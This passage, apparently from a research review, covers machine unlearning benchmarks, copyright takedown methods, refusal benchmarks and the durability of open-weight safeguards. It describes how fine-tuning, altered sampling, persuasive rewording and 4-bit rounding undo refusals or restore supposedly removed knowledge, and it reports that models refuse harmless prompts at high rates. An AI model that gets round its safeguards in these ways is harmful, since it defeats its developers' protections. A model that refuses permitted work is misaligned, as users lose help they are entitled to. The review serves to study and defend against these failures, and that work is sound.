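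The Books scores are harder to interpret. Gradient ascent left the Books model with no memorization and no utility, yet its score of −25% counts as under-unlearning. This is possibly because the forgotten and held-out texts differ in ways unrelated to training, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge can shift the baseline. For example, if the retrained model's AUC were 0.67, a broken model whose outputs did not distinguish the two sets would have an AUC of 0.50 and score (0.50 − 0.67)/0.67, or −25%.

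Later work found the score unstable in other ways. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that Min-K% Prob can vary widely between random samples of the data. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), whose tests included MUSE, concludes that current approximate methods offer no privacy guarantee that holds across random seeds.

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic check of the metrics themselves. They trained 30 models on the facts to be forgotten, in varied forms, and 30 on similar data without those facts, then measured how well each of 12 metrics distinguished the two groups. Min-K% Prob did better, with an AUC of 0.93, than ROUGE, which MUSE uses for its memorization scores and which had an AUC of 0.79. Next they took unlearned models that had passed on a given metric and rounded their parameters to 4 bits, a common way to make models smaller.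 On a scale where 1 means the result holds after rounding, Min-K% Prob scored 0.48 and ROUGE 0.93.

Dorna and colleagues therefore advise against relying on membership tests alone. They preferred extraction strength, which measures how much of a text a model must be given before it can complete the rest. It did well on both tests, scoring 0.92 and 0.95. The exact figures from these experiments may not apply to MUSE, because they came from a model with a billion parameters and TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors. A changed verdict may also be correct. If rounding brings the memory back, the data was still in the model and the first verdict was wrong.

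MUSE's two memorization scores have a separate weakness. By default, they are based on a single answer built from the model's most probable tokens, whereas real systems usually sample, as Shi and colleagues did in the Harry Potter audit. *Leak@k* (2025) tested unlearned models on MUSE's News corpus and two other benchmarks, and found that when answers were sampled, the models still revealed information they were supposed to have unlearned.

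### The scores in 2026

Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, reported some of the best recent results. Their method solves a single least-squares problem, with no training, to find a change to selected layers. This change pushes the model's output away from words distinctive of the forget set while altering its output on retained text as little as possible. On MUSE, the method took about 20 seconds, while SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, took at least 36 minutes. They also repeated the evaluation after rounding the model's weights to 4 bits.

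| Corpus and model | Verbatim | Knowledge | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, retrained | 20.8 | 33.3 | 0% | 53.8 |
| News, SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 72.9% | 39.7 |
| News, SimNPO at 4 bits | 38.7 | 48.2 | −99.8% | 47.4 |
| News, GROM | 15.7 | 24.0 | −3.8% | 26.4 |
| News, GROM at 4 bits | 13.5 | 22.8 | 0.5% | 20.9 |
| Books, retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0% | 74.5 |
| Books, SimNPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | −19.8% | 48.3 |
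| Books, SimNPO at 4 bits | 72.5 | 34.0 | −59.4% | 52.4 |
| Books, GROM | 2.4 | 36.9 | −0.2% | 65.6 |
| Books, GROM at 4 bits | 2.9 | 29.4 | 2.1% | 45.1 |

SimNPO had perfect scores on both memorization measures for Books, but most of the copying returned when the model's parameters were rounded. GROM's memorization scores stayed low after rounding, but its utility fell, from 65.6 to 45.1 on Books. Its privacy leakage was close to zero on both corpora, with and without rounding. No method in the 2024 study achieved this while keeping the model usable. Before rounding, GROM kept most of the model's utility on Books but lost about half on News, more than the NPO variants that protected utility had lost two years earlier. The 2024 finding that unlearning reduces utility too much still holds for News, but is much weaker for Books if the parameters are not rounded.

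### Copyrighted text and characters

It counts as a failure in MUSE when a model correctly answers a question about a book it was supposed to unlearn. Copyright law is narrower because it protects an author's expression but not the facts. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) based *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* on this distinction and gave models credit for retaining the facts. Huang is the third of its eight authors.

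"Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models" tests three ways to keep a model from reproducing copyrighted text, which are instructions not to reproduce it, filters that act while the model is generating, and unlearning. The tests use news articles and books, and cover both text the model has memorized and text a retrieval system has placed in its prompt. Eight similarity measures, from exact matches to closeness in meaning, show how much each model copies. Other tests cover factual knowledge from the protected texts, general ability and speed.

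No remedy did well on every measure. Instructions and a filter against exact matches reduced copying but didn't prevent it. Unlearning also reduced copying, but it removed much of the factual knowledge too. That is a loss if copyright is the only concern, and a method with excellent MUSE scores could then be a poor choice. Someone who wants private facts deleted needs the knowledge removed, so a single knowledge score can't serve both purposes.

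Images raise a further difficulty because copyright can protect a character however it is drawn. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024; Huang is one of three joint first authors) tested image and video models on 50 popular characters. They checked whether each output showed the character and whether it still matched the user's request. Models often drew characters that the prompt never named, in some cases from only two generic keywords. A filter that looks for names therefore misses many cases, and users can infringe by accident. Rewriting the user's prompt, as OpenAI's DALL-E did, was not enough, but it worked better when combined with an instruction telling the model what to leave out.

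### Removing data and suppressing outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, which appeared in December 2024, makes the wider argument. It is by Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, a large group of computer scientists and lawyers, with Huang as ninth author. The paper distinguishes between removing the influence of particular training data from a model's parameters and stopping the model from producing certain outputs, both of which people call unlearning. It argues that achieving either goal does not achieve the other.

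Their running example is Spider-Man. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of him and retrain, and the model might still draw him by combining what it learned from other material. MUSE's standard of perfect unlearning, a model retrained without the Harry Potter novels, shows the same effect. It scored 28.9 on questions about the novels, almost half the original model's 59.4, probably because it was also trained on the fan wiki. Conversely, a filter can block every picture of Spider-Man without changing the model's parameters. MUSE's version of the Who's Harry Potter method works in a similar way. It changes only the probabilities of the next word, so anyone who has the parameters can run the original model without it.

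Cooper and colleagues also argue that suppressing a model's outputs may not satisfy a right to have personal data erased, because that right concerns the data a company holds. Copyright infringement often depends on whether an output is too similar to a protected work, and deleting the work from the training data does not guarantee that outputs will be different enough. Whether an output does harm can also depend on how someone later uses it, which no change to the model can control. The researchers do not dismiss unlearning, but they conclude that it is not a general-purpose way to make a model comply with the law, and that regulators who ask for it should specify which result they want.

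The argument may demand too much where the aim is to limit copying. Courts and regulators often accept reasonable efforts, and a method that makes copying rare may be worth requiring even if it guarantees nothing. This objection is weaker for erasure, where the person making the request cannot verify what remains in the model.

Researchers now often draw the same distinction. Batorski and colleagues cite surveys from 2025 that warn against confusing suppressed behaviour, changed parameters and guaranteed deletion. Yet they also present GROM as removing content from the parameters, because rounding does not bring it back. That evidence rules out one way the content could return. GROM's edit makes characteristic words less likely, so it may be a more durable form of suppression, built into the parameters.

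## How well model safeguards last, and who may test them

Developers also use unlearning and refusal training to stop models from giving harmful help. Huang was first author of *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs* (2023), which found that changing how open models sample text could undo their safety training. Tests under default settings alone had therefore overstated how safe the models were. In 2024, Boyi Wei, Kaixuan Huang, Yangsibo Huang and others found that limited changes to a model's parameters could remove its safety training.

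### How often models refuse

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models refuse unsafe requests. Huang is one of its four lead authors. Ten earlier datasets covered some topics far more than others. They had about three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm, for example, so a model could do badly on self-harm and still get a good overall score.

The group merged the categories of the earlier datasets and split up vague ones such as "illegal activities". GPT-4 then sorted the existing requests into the new categories, and four of the researchers revised the list until every request fit one. The final list has 44 categories, including harassment, fraud, sexual content and legal advice. Each has ten requests, for a total of 440.

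Xie and colleagues also rewrote every request in 20 ways, adding 8,800 prompts. They used six writing styles (such as slang, misspellings and technical terms), five persuasion techniques, four codes or ciphers, and five languages other than English.

A response counts as "fulfilment" if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology. Six of the researchers labelled 7,040 responses by hand. They used 2,640 of these labels to train automatic judges and the other 4,400 to test them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

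κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with people (κ × 100) | Time for 440 responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.9 | 260 seconds |
| Mistral 7B, as released | 53.9 | 18 seconds |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on the labels | 81.0 | 11 seconds |
| Search for refusal phrases | 37.3 | about 0 seconds |

About 30% of the labelled responses fulfilled the request. If a judge finds the same share, it would agree with the human labellers 58% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.81 means they agree about 92% of the time. The group used the fine-tuned Mistral model as its judge. The benchmark's own authors labelled all the responses, so the kappa measures how well the judge applies their definition of fulfilment.

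The 56 models they tested differed widely. Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 fulfilled fewer than 10% of the requests, GPT-4o 30% and Llama 3 70B 35%. Eight models, including some from Mistral, fulfilled more than half. Newer versions were not always stricter. Llama 3 70B fulfilled more requests than Llama 2 70B (35%, up from 12%), but Gemini 1.5 fulfilled fewer than Gemini Pro (7%, down from 33%). Nearly all models refused most requests involving harassment or crimes against children, while most gave legal advice.

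The wording of a request also affected how often models fulfilled it. In the eight models tested on the rewritten requests, technical terms raised fulfilment by 8 to 19 percentage points, and persuasion raised it by as much as 67. Coded requests usually lowered it, but mainly because the models couldn't read them and replied with nonsense, which counts as refusal. A low score can therefore reflect a lack of ability, and a more capable model may lose this accidental protection. GPT-4o, the most capable of the eight, fulfilled more requests in two of the four codes than in plain English.

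A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on SORRY-Bench. *OR-Bench* (Cui, 2025) tests for unnecessary refusals with 80,000 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. In *RefusalBench*, which covers biology, nine newer models each refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, but the share of harmless prompts they refused ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6.

### Two defences for open-weight models

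These scores describe models as their developers released them. Once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor users or block accounts, and a little fine-tuning can remove ordinary refusal training. Two teams proposed more durable defences in 2024. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined both. Huang is the fourth of its ten authors. Another is Nicholas Carlini, who led the attack on InstaHide.

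A threat model specifies what an attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack. Qi and colleagues give the example of burglary-resistant safes, where a TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Anyone with an open-weight model can change its parameters in any way, so a general claim of durability requires testing against every kind of change. Both teams had limited their claims to fine-tuning, and Qi and colleagues mostly kept to the same limits.

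One of the defences, RepNoise, trains a model until its internal representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

The other is TAR, from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It starts by scrambling the model's representations of hazardous knowledge. It then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the parameters θ to minimise

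λ₁ · E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L₂(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and E is the average over such attacks. L₁ is low when the attacked model's predictions on hazardous text remain uncertain, L₂ is low when the model before the attack keeps its ordinary abilities, and the λ's weight the two terms. The first version of the paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning (each step is one update of the parameters) and reported tests against 28 "adversaries".

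The TAR team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions require expertise related to hazardous subjects but are not dangerous themselves. Each has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

### Why the first tests misled

RepNoise's developers had presented the fine-tuning data in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues repeated the test five times with the data shuffled. The published figures were within the range of their results, but in some settings the worst run left the model almost as harmful as one without the defence. For TAR, they repeated three attacks that had reportedly failed or only partly worked. In the worst of five runs, each attack raised accuracy on the biology questions above 60%, close to the unprotected model's.

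The RepNoise test was further flawed because 75.3% of its questions also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model. The first released TAR model scored near 25% when testers compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but over 45% when they used the model's normal chat format and had people or GPT-4o read its full answers.

TAR's developers also reported results averaged across 28 adversaries, which hid the failures. Twenty of the adversaries used the same basic approach on the same data with different settings. Only two used a form of fine-tuning that broke the defence, so those failures had little effect on the average. The worst result matters more than the average because an attacker needs only one method that works.

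An updated TAR model no longer had the chat-format problem, but it was overcautious about harmless biology and performed worse on a range of ordinary tasks. It also answered some harmful requests that the original model would have refused.

Under both defences, models regained much of the lost ability after further training on material that did not teach it. Qi and colleagues concluded that the models had probably retained the information, and that researchers should be careful about calling such methods "unlearning". They advise developers to specify which changes a defence should withstand, design attacks for that defence, repeat them with different random seeds and report the worst result. A defence meant to withstand only some changes can still be useful, for example if it keeps ordinary users from removing safeguards by accident. The study re-examined only two defences and does not show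 that a durable one is impossible.

### The reply from TAR's developers

In a revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed two of the problems. Some of the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained hazardous material, which explained the chat-format result. They also found that a fault in widely used software had overridden their random seeds, so the tests had presented data in orders already used to train the defence. After they corrected this, results at 1,000 steps varied, but the defence held consistently for 500 steps against nearly all the attacks they tried.

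The table shows their new biology results. RMU and LLMU are earlier unlearning methods, and general accuracy is the score on unrelated exam questions.

| Model | General accuracy | Hazardous biology, before attacks | Hazardous biology, average after 26 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

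TAR is clearly harder to undo than the earlier methods, but it lowered general accuracy by an average of 10.6 points across the three subjects. It did less well at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

The new claim is closer to what Qi's group had recommended because it assumes an attacker with limited computing power. The main results are still averages, however, and Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that some kinds of fine-tuning work better against TAR than others. Nobody can recall the model once someone gets around the defence, which they accept will eventually happen, but they argue that making attacks harder at the outset is worthwhile.

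### Is the knowledge gone?

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), by Jakub Łucki, Huang and others, found that attackers could recover much of the hazardous knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues replied that some such tests add new information to the model. The UK AI Security Institute, where three of the authors work, published that paper.

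In one experiment, they used a model released before TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors. They trained it on some multiple-choice questions from a version of TOFU, and its accuracy on the remaining questions improved. The model could not have been recovering old knowledge, so it must have learned something from the new training, such as patterns in how the questions were written. If a model that had undergone unlearning showed a similar gain after "relearning", it would look as if the unlearning had failed.

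They also calculated how much information an attacker's prompt can carry. A prompt of 100 tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of 32,000, can hold about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. Łucki's group had reached about 55% accuracy on nearly 1,300 four-option questions, and storing that many correct answers takes roughly 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits. The prompt could in principle have contained those answers, but Łucki's group had fitted it to fewer than ten questions, so it is unlikely to have held answers to all the rest.

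Feng and colleagues conclude that current tests may both overstate and understate how well unlearning works. Their objection applies most strongly to multiple-choice tests and less to the RepNoise result, in which the model again gave harmful answers in ordinary prose after training on harmless data.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that researchers still rely on indirect measures because retraining a modern language model from scratch to get a standard like MUSE's is computationally infeasible. Another survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), calls current unlearning methods immature.

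### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can avoid having to remove hazardous knowledge from a model by keeping it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on filtered data. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a small classifier to review some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

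The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The group reports that this was more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after training, and found no loss of unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't restore the filtered knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful material.

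Filtering did not stop a model from using hazardous information supplied in its prompt, for example by a search tool. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but none of the defences worked when the model was both fine-tuned and given the information. Filtering also appears unsuitable for preventing tendencies such as toxic language, which don't depend on specific facts.

The experiments used fairly weak models without instruction training, and the tests covered only factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, which applies even more strongly to TAR's 500 steps. They expect getting good training data to be an attacker's main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

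They also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so they used subsets that are harder to guess. This finding weakens one piece of evidence against TAR, because its score of just over 45% in the chat format does not by itself prove that the model still had the knowledge. The scores above 60% after fine-tuning are harder to explain by guessing.

### Assuming that the safeguard fails

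Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI instead assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals and train it further for harmful work. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did both themselves, for biology and cybersecurity, and kept the resulting models private. They considered an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

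Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its abilities. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3, then one of the company's leading closed models, by one point on one test and scored below it on the other three. OpenAI had judged o3 below its threshold for "High" risk, which in biology means substantially helping novices create known threats. SecureBio, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in, found the altered model about equal to o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with web browsing. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models, and this conclusion contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

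This comparison is more useful than a refusal rate because it estimates what an attacker would gain. OpenAI didn't give rival open models the same harmful training, so it probably underestimated what they could do and overstated what gpt-oss added. Comparison with existing models is also a weak rule for deciding releases, because a series of models could each add only a little but add a great deal together.

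The paper also contrasts O'Brien's strict filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which removed everything it flagged, with OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets, with no clear effect on the model's biology scores, so partial filtering may achieve little.

### Accidents and attacks

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, had argued that developers need to consider both kinds of risk. The durability study applies this distinction to safeguards, treating accidental removal by an average user as a safety problem and removal by any determined attacker as a security problem. A safeguard can therefore be adequate for safety but not for security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) also treats the two as separate disciplines and recommends a common framework, with tests for both kinds of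 failure and teams from several fields.

One objection is that a combined framework can hide which standard a safeguard has met. Developers who insist on the security standard for open-weight models may discard measures that prevent many accidents, but if they report only average behaviour, they may overlook the few people who could do the most damage. The aims can also conflict, because publishing a flaw in detail helps attackers as well as the researchers trying to fix it. Considering both aims does not settle which should take priority.

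### Who may test

Qi's group could re-examine RepNoise and TAR because their developers had published the models and code. Researchers who study closed models depend on the company's permission. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent tests for most sensitive flaws. Some researchers had lost their accounts without warning, and others feared lawsuits. Huang is the seventh of the paper's 23 authors.

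Huang and her coauthors asked companies for two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith researchers from legal action if they followed the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension. To keep malicious users from claiming the same protection, companies could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers, or provide a fair appeal after a suspension.

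The evidence for a chilling effect came largely from the authors' experience and informal discussions with colleagues, so it doesn't show how much research companies have prevented. Companies can also object that a dangerous request looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or a criminal. Approving researchers in advance reduces that risk, but it could exclude people without connections to a recognised institution, and Longpre and colleagues had criticised the companies' existing access programmes for similar favouritism. More people can use an appeals process, but only after their research has been interrupted. A voluntary promise also depends on the company's willingness to keep it.

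Companies have since brought in outsiders of their own choosing, as OpenAI did with SecureBio. The White House has given leading AI companies until December 31, 2026 to hire outside auditors, according to Reuters ("Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor," December 2026).

An auditor works under contract and may see internal systems and records that the public cannot. An independent researcher usually sees less but can choose what to investigate and publish findings the company dislikes. Longpre and colleagues warned of conflicts of interest when a company has a say in who audits it. The safe harbor was meant to protect researchers the company has not chosen, which hiring auditors does not do.
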